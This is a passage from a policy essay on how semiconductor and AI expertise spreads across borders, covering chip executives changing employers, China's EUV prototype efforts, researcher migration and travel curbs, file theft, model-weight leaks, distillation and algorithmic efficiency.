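TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a Taiwanese law firm's account, describes what followed. Liang taught at a South Korean university whose main backer was Samsung, TSMC's rival. His agreement not to compete with TSMC ran out in February 2011, and that July he became a chief technology officer for research at Samsung. TSMC sued. The first court ordered him to keep TSMC's secrets but let him work where he liked. The appeal court also barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban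 that August, four months before it ended. It was the first time a Taiwanese court had stopped a former executive from working for a competitor after such an agreement had expired.

By then Samsung had benefited from four years of Liang's work. Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres, and a smaller number means finer circuits. Liang persuaded Samsung to skip a generation and go straight from 28 to 14 nanometres, and Samsung began mass production about half a year before TSMC had an equivalent process. Experts commissioned by TSMC found that Samsung's chips, once very different from TSMC's, had become extremely similar after 2009. The final ruling barred Liang from passing on secrets but did not settle how much he had already told Samsung. TSMC also argued that he could have saved Samsung time and money without disclosing any secret, by advising it which direction to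 take. Such advice is close to what the weapons designers meant by judgment.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. He wrote in late 2020 that his team had finished developing a 7-nanometre process, and the company had completed it by 2022. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018. SMIC developed its process without EUV machines. Engineers can make finer circuits with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and produces more faulty chips.

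Liang's two moves suggest that his skill mattered at both companies, but that the lack of the best machines limited what he could achieve at SMIC. Business Next, a Taiwanese business magazine, draws a broader conclusion from his career, that people matter in this industry and EUV machines do not. Samsung was already one of the world's largest chipmakers and could buy any machine it wanted, and he helped it briefly overtake TSMC. SMIC could not buy the best machines, and although it got further with his help than the controls were meant to allow, it stayed years behind. SMIC had also started from a weaker position than Samsung, so the machines explain only part of the difference.

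### The copy of the Dutch machine

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret government laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine early in 2025. According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

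Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. They worked under false names. China had begun an aggressive search for chip experts abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts of lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk, and received bonuses for success. The informants said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' knowledge. The laboratory also needed equipment, and used parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Japan.

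The project resembles the Soviet institutes in Germany in 1945 more than the Khan network. Both the project and the institutes brought skilled people, actual equipment and government money together in one place, and young engineers learned by handling the equipment. The recruits also fit Carrigan's finding about returning nationals.

Reuters relied entirely on unnamed people for its account of the prototype, its date, the false names and the part that ASML veterans played. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) summarised the report without adding evidence. Reuters checked some of the surrounding facts in public records. It reviewed the recruitment policies and found that a team at a Chinese state institute under Lin Nan, who had led light-source technology at ASML, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources within 18 months. It also found older ASML machines for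 sale at Chinese auctions.

ASML confirmed that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. It did not confirm that former employees had built a copy, and said only that it cannot control where they work. The company has little power over them. European privacy law limits its ability to track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and went on working in Beijing. The Dutch government has since been preparing rules that would make research institutions screen staff who work with sensitive technology.

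### How long the bottleneck may last

Some Chinese progress became public in October 2026, when Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source. The company says that 90 per cent of the prototype's components are Chinese. Its power was 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the source is still three to five years from mass production because of its low power and doubts about its long-term stability.

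| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | April 2025 | China needs "many, many years" to develop EUV technology |
| Chinese government, according to Reuters' informants | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the project | December 2025 | Working chips by 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | Light source on the market in three to five years |
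| Experts in *The Korea Herald* | October 2026 | Doubtful that China will have a viable machine within ten years |

The last estimate comes from Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China might be publicising its prototypes to persuade the United States that the restrictions were pointless. He recalled that China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, and said he had not yet heard of a factory using it for mass production. His recollection is a reason not to take the Chinese dates at face value.

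The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a prototype that prints a few working chips in 2030 could still be years from a machine that a factory would buy. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but its customers' first commercial chips came in 2019. The Chinese effort began around 2019 and took about six years to reach a prototype. If the people close to it are right about 2030, its first chips will have taken about eleven years. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, thinks China has an advantage because existing commercial EUV machines show that the goal is reachable. China also has samples of many of the parts, and people who have built them.

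The project's greatest difficulty is with the optics. ASML gets its mirrors from Carl Zeiss, a German company that takes months to make them, and Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged largely because the project could not get similar ones. The ASML veterans knew how the whole machine worked, but they lacked Zeiss's skill in making mirrors. The main constraint seems to have shifted from ASML's knowledge to Zeiss's.

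China's work on the older DUV machines gives an idea of what follows a working prototype. In July 2026 the Straits Times reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from other Chinese lithography firms, had begun producing the more advanced immersion type of DUV machine. It planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts ASML's output at 130 a year. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that run reliably through thousands of wafers. The Chinese machines still need testing, and Chinese chipmakers continue to buy from ASML. China therefore remains exposed, probably for several more years, to a Western decision to stop selling or servicing the older machines.

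## How AI knowledge spreads without the chips

Chip controls do not block the other ways a laboratory can learn to build advanced AI. Researchers move between employers and countries, companies publish papers, thieves copy files, and anyone with an account can train a model on another model's answers. These routes help only a recipient with capable engineers and some compute of its own. China has both, and most of the recent evidence is about China.

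### Where AI researchers train and work

Most counts of leading researchers are based on authors at NeurIPS, a selective annual machine learning conference. In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026), Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. They grouped researchers by the country where they earned their first degree.

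| Authors at NeurIPS | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-educated authors in the US for each US-educated author in China | 46 | 30 |

China now employs more of these authors than the United States, and the percentages imply that about 39 points of its 41% share are people who took their first degree in China. In the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but it still has trouble attracting foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Ma and Yang count a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States.

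These figures cover only people who publish. Google was the top employer in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, which may be partly because companies are keeping more of their work secret. The 2022 count also used a much smaller sample, and in another summary of that year's data the United States has 42 per cent and China 28. Differences in method could explain a few points, but hardly the 14-point rise in China's share.

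Few Chinese AI researchers seem to have returned from long careers in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the best whose weights anyone can download. Yang's case, like Qian Xuesen's, shows how much one returning researcher can matter even when most stay.

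In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart looked up the 356 people credited on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, a leading AI laboratory, and found career records for 271. Of these, 145 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had spent time at an American institution, and their work was the most cited. Among the 31 people credited on all seven papers, ten had only been at Chinese institutions.

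Johnston and Zegart also report that about 70 per cent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, and treat this as an American failure to keep talent. But they sampled people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it is unsurprising that most are in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, which is the right way to measure how many leave, and found that one in ten did. The DeepSeek data are better evidence that China can now train researchers for a leading laboratory at home. About two thirds of the core team had some foreign experience, however, so the data don't show that China could have managed without it.

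### What governments do about researchers

The American government restricts the people channel mainly through visas. In 2020 it suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. More recently it proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. Ma and Yang think visa rules and jobs in China's own AI industry are among the reasons more Chinese researchers stay at home.

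These limits also reduce America's own supply of AI talent. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-related doctorates at American universities. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, April 2026) reported Stanford's finding that the flow of technology experts into the United States was slowing to a trickle.

A second American tool, the deemed export rule, applies inside the country. Under this rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in the United States. Published research is exempt, which puts most academic AI outside the rule. The Commerce Department also exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement in its October 2022 chip controls. American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers, and requiring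 a licence for each of them would have hurt the industry the controls were meant to protect.

In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. State employees in sensitive work had faced such rules for years. Officials had been alarmed when Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing barred Manus's chief executive and chief researcher from leaving the country during its review and blocked the purchase, according to heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*.

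In September Chinese authorities told some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that this is not a general ban and that outsiders don't know how many families it covers. New exit rules took effect on 15 September. Officials may stop people from leaving China if they break technology export rules or if officials consider them a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

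Iraq also barred its nuclear scientists from leaving, but their skills decayed because they had no weapons work. Chinese AI researchers have plenty of work, so China's travel limits will probably preserve more skill than Iraq's did. The limits may also push people to leave earlier. According to Bloomberg, cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), ambitious researchers may have to choose between staying for good and leaving at the start of their careers, before anyone considers them important.

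Together, the two governments' measures affect ordinary engineers most. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If Li is right, the skills that papers leave out will spread more slowly between the two countries, in both directions.

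### What papers and products reveal

AI researchers publish far more than nuclear physicists could after 1940. Hatz recounts how, before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best. AI companies have become more secretive for commercial reasons. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the compute used to train it.

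A product can still reveal that something is possible, as the British bomb test of 1952 did in France. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released R1, which matched o1 on many tests, and published a paper describing the method. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek's researchers may already have been working on the idea, so they may have learned from o1's release only that it was worth more effort.

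Others began using DeepSeek's method within days of its publication. The method gives a model problems with checkable answers and rewards it for getting them right. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues used it to teach a small model an arithmetic game for less than $30 in computing, and reported that the model had begun to check its own work. They reproduced the idea on a toy problem, much as an early Berkeley cyclotron showed the principle of a much bigger one. Their model was not as good as R1, which DeepSeek had built on a large general model that took about two months to train on 2,048 chips.

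### Stolen files

The leading criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between 2022 and 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. During this time he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founding another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

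Ding had told potential investors that his company could copy Google's computing platform and improve on it. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had done so. The files described how to make thousands of chips work as one machine, which is of little use to a company without them. The centrifuge documents that Karl Heinz Schaab gave Iraq had a similar limit.

Rival American companies also accuse each other of taking secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, but a federal judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI itself had taken or used its secrets. The judge allowed xAI to refile. Courts can punish someone who copies files, but they can do little about what a new employee remembers. California law also voids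 most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher there can join a rival immediately, which Liang Mong-song could not do in Taiwan.

### Copying a finished model

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run a copy. They resemble fissile material more closely than chips do, because the expensive work of training is already done. Someone who steals the weights of a model that took 30,000 chips to train can run it on a few chips and adapt it at modest cost. Unlike stolen uranium, stolen weights also remain with their owner, and the thief can make more copies for free. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on an ordinary disk.

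The best-known leaks of model weights came through people with permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an early model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said that a customer's employee had leaked it. Neither model was the best available at the time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking into servers. RAND doubted that any company could yet keep out a top intelligence service determined to get in.

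AI knowledge spreads most widely through open release, in which companies publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Many companies do this, and much of what spreads this way now goes from China to the rest of the world. In September 2025, 63 per cent of the new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups build on Kimi or on Alibaba's Qwen. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models also let China put AI cheaply into factories, logistics and robots.

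Open weights let a country with little compute run a capable model without training one, so controls on a few thousand chips no longer determine whether it has advanced AI at all. The controls still limit how many copies it can run and whether it can train a better model. Weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model, so a country that has only the weights gets one model and has to wait for the next release.

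### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies do this legitimately with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained six smaller models on answers from its R1 model and released them.

The technique can be very cheap. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into Alpaca, an assistant that behaved much like an early OpenAI model, by training it on 52,000 examples the OpenAI model had generated. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), from researchers at Berkeley, tested such imitations and found that they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little of the gap in knowledge. Later results were more impressive. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff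 and colleagues trained a strong Chinese open model for 26 minutes on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google model, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics.

The two results are consistent if distillation mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, because the Alpaca team started from a weak model and the s1 team from a strong one. In that case, absorptive capacity matters for models as it did for centrifuge buyers. Someone still has to train the strong starting model, which takes a great deal of compute.

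| Who made the allegation | When | What it alleged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2025 | It had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| China's internet regulator, according to Gizmodo | September 2026 | It was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Claude |

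DeepSeek replied in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It added that its general model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Anthropic's allegation is the most specific. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and patterns of use, and that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. It did not publish the records, and it competes with the companies it accused. The regulator's inquiry, which InternetUA mentions, is interesting because a Chinese authority has no reason to help Anthropic. But a company might forward queries to give its customers better answers, without training on them.

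Even if all the allegations are true, they do not show how much the Chinese models gained. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million answers come to about 0.2 per cent of that. They could not have replaced the main training, but they could have saved a good deal of work on skills a model learns afterwards, such as writing software. A company that relies on distillation also has to wait until the stronger model is on sale, so it can follow closely but will struggle to get ahead.

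### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a given level of AI capability requires. It improves when researchers find better designs, training data or ways of using the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The table applies this rate to a model that first took 10^26 operations to train. The last column is based on an assumed 90 days of training and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40 per cent of its peak.

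| Years after the first model | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 150 |

A fixed threshold becomes easier to stay under each year, because the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling. The American licensing system of January 2025, since abandoned, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At a sixfold annual decline, a developer could match such a model a year later with a sixth of the computation and stay outside the rule. After three years, matching it would take fewer than the roughly 570 chips at which the new rule on foreign data centres begins to apply. The government could lower the threshold sixfold each year, but it would soon be licensing universities and ordinary companies.

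The rate is uncertain. In a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and other researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall to 4.4 × 10^24 operations after three years, nearly ten times the figure in the table, so the threshold would still fail, but more slowly.

Better algorithms don't erase the lead of whoever has more compute, because the leader can use them too. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, both use the same algorithms and neither adds chips. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the follower matches the leader's present model after about 15 months, since 6 to the power 1.29 is about 10. By then the leader has improved too, and its advantage is still tenfold. If the follower also learns of each improvement a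 year late, it needs about 27 months. Secrecy about algorithms therefore adds to the delay created by a lead in chips.

Faster progress shortens the lead in time. If both sides also triple their compute every year, their effective compute grows eighteenfold a year, and the same tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of only about ten months. A government that measures its lead in chips could see no change while its lead in time shrinks by a third.

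A fixed threshold could also fail much sooner than three years. A developer with good enough algorithms could train a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a rule set at that level would not cover it even at release.

Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If most compute goes on experiments, chip controls probably slow a rival's research more than any single training run suggests, but a rule that counts only the operations in the final run leaves out most of the compute.

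### How much of the skill is tacit

Pan's group and the s1 team started from a finished model and used only a handful of chips. Training a large model from scratch takes other skills. Meta's researchers kept a log while they trained OPT, a language model with 175 billion weights, on about 1,000 chips over two months in 2021 and 2022. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and when the training itself went wrong, the researchers adjusted its settings by hand through trial and error. In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Over one 54-day stretch, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, but only three stops needed significant work from engineers because software handled the rest.

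Over those two years Meta automated much of the work its engineers had once done by hand, as manufacturers built the PCR technician's skill into a machine. It also published both accounts, so a newcomer today starts with more help than Meta had in 2021, but may still need practice. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 without ever having to go back to an earlier saved copy, but its parent company, an investment fund, had been running thousands of chips for years.

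Practice on one kind of chip does not fully carry over to another. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and had gone back to using Nvidia's. DeepSeek had the chips, its own experts and Huawei's experts, but still lacked software that worked well enough. Universities have a milder version of this problem. A student writer in The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* complains that most doctoral students at Stanford write overlapping tools for their experiments, even though they share a computer cluster.

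Companies behave as if experience were scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta would not offer that much for knowledge it could get from published papers. But some of the money may have been for secrets that a person could write down in an afternoon, and some for depriving a rival of its staff, so the offers are weak evidence about tacit skill in particular.

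Judgment about which experiments are worth running is probably the hardest part of AI knowledge to write down, and weapons designers also said they could not put this kind of judgment into a textbook. But AI researchers can relearn it faster, because a small AI experiment may give a result the same day, while a nuclear test took months to prepare. Researchers with enough chips can learn from many mistakes quickly. Chip controls therefore also restrict the spread of knowledge through people, because they limit how much a rival's researchers can practise.

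### When software does the research

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. An early example was AlphaEvolve, which Google described in May 2025. It repeatedly rewrote pieces of code, tested them and kept the best versions. It sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1 per cent, and did in days work that had taken engineers weeks.

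If an AI agent can do a research engineer's job, the model's weights contain the engineer's skill, whether or not anyone can put it into words, and that skill can be copied and sent like any other file. A cyclotron builder could work in only one laboratory at a time, and an expert like Zippe could train only the people near him. A laboratory that obtains the weights of a good research agent can run as many copies as it has chips for. Stealing the weights would therefore provide research labour as well as the model itself, and an open release would make the same labour available to everyone.

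If AI agents could do researchers' work, compute would matter more, because the size of a laboratory's research workforce would depend on its chips. Recruiting engineers and restricting their travel would matter less. Agents would still lack a laboratory's private experience, such as its records of failed experiments, but that is mostly stored in files that a thief could copy along with the weights. The main obstacle is that today's agents still depend on people to choose the problems and notice when a result is wrong. Until that changes, a country that has the weights and the chips but few good researchers will get less out of them than China would. A country in Libya's position would still be better off than before, because an agent can explain what the drawings left out.
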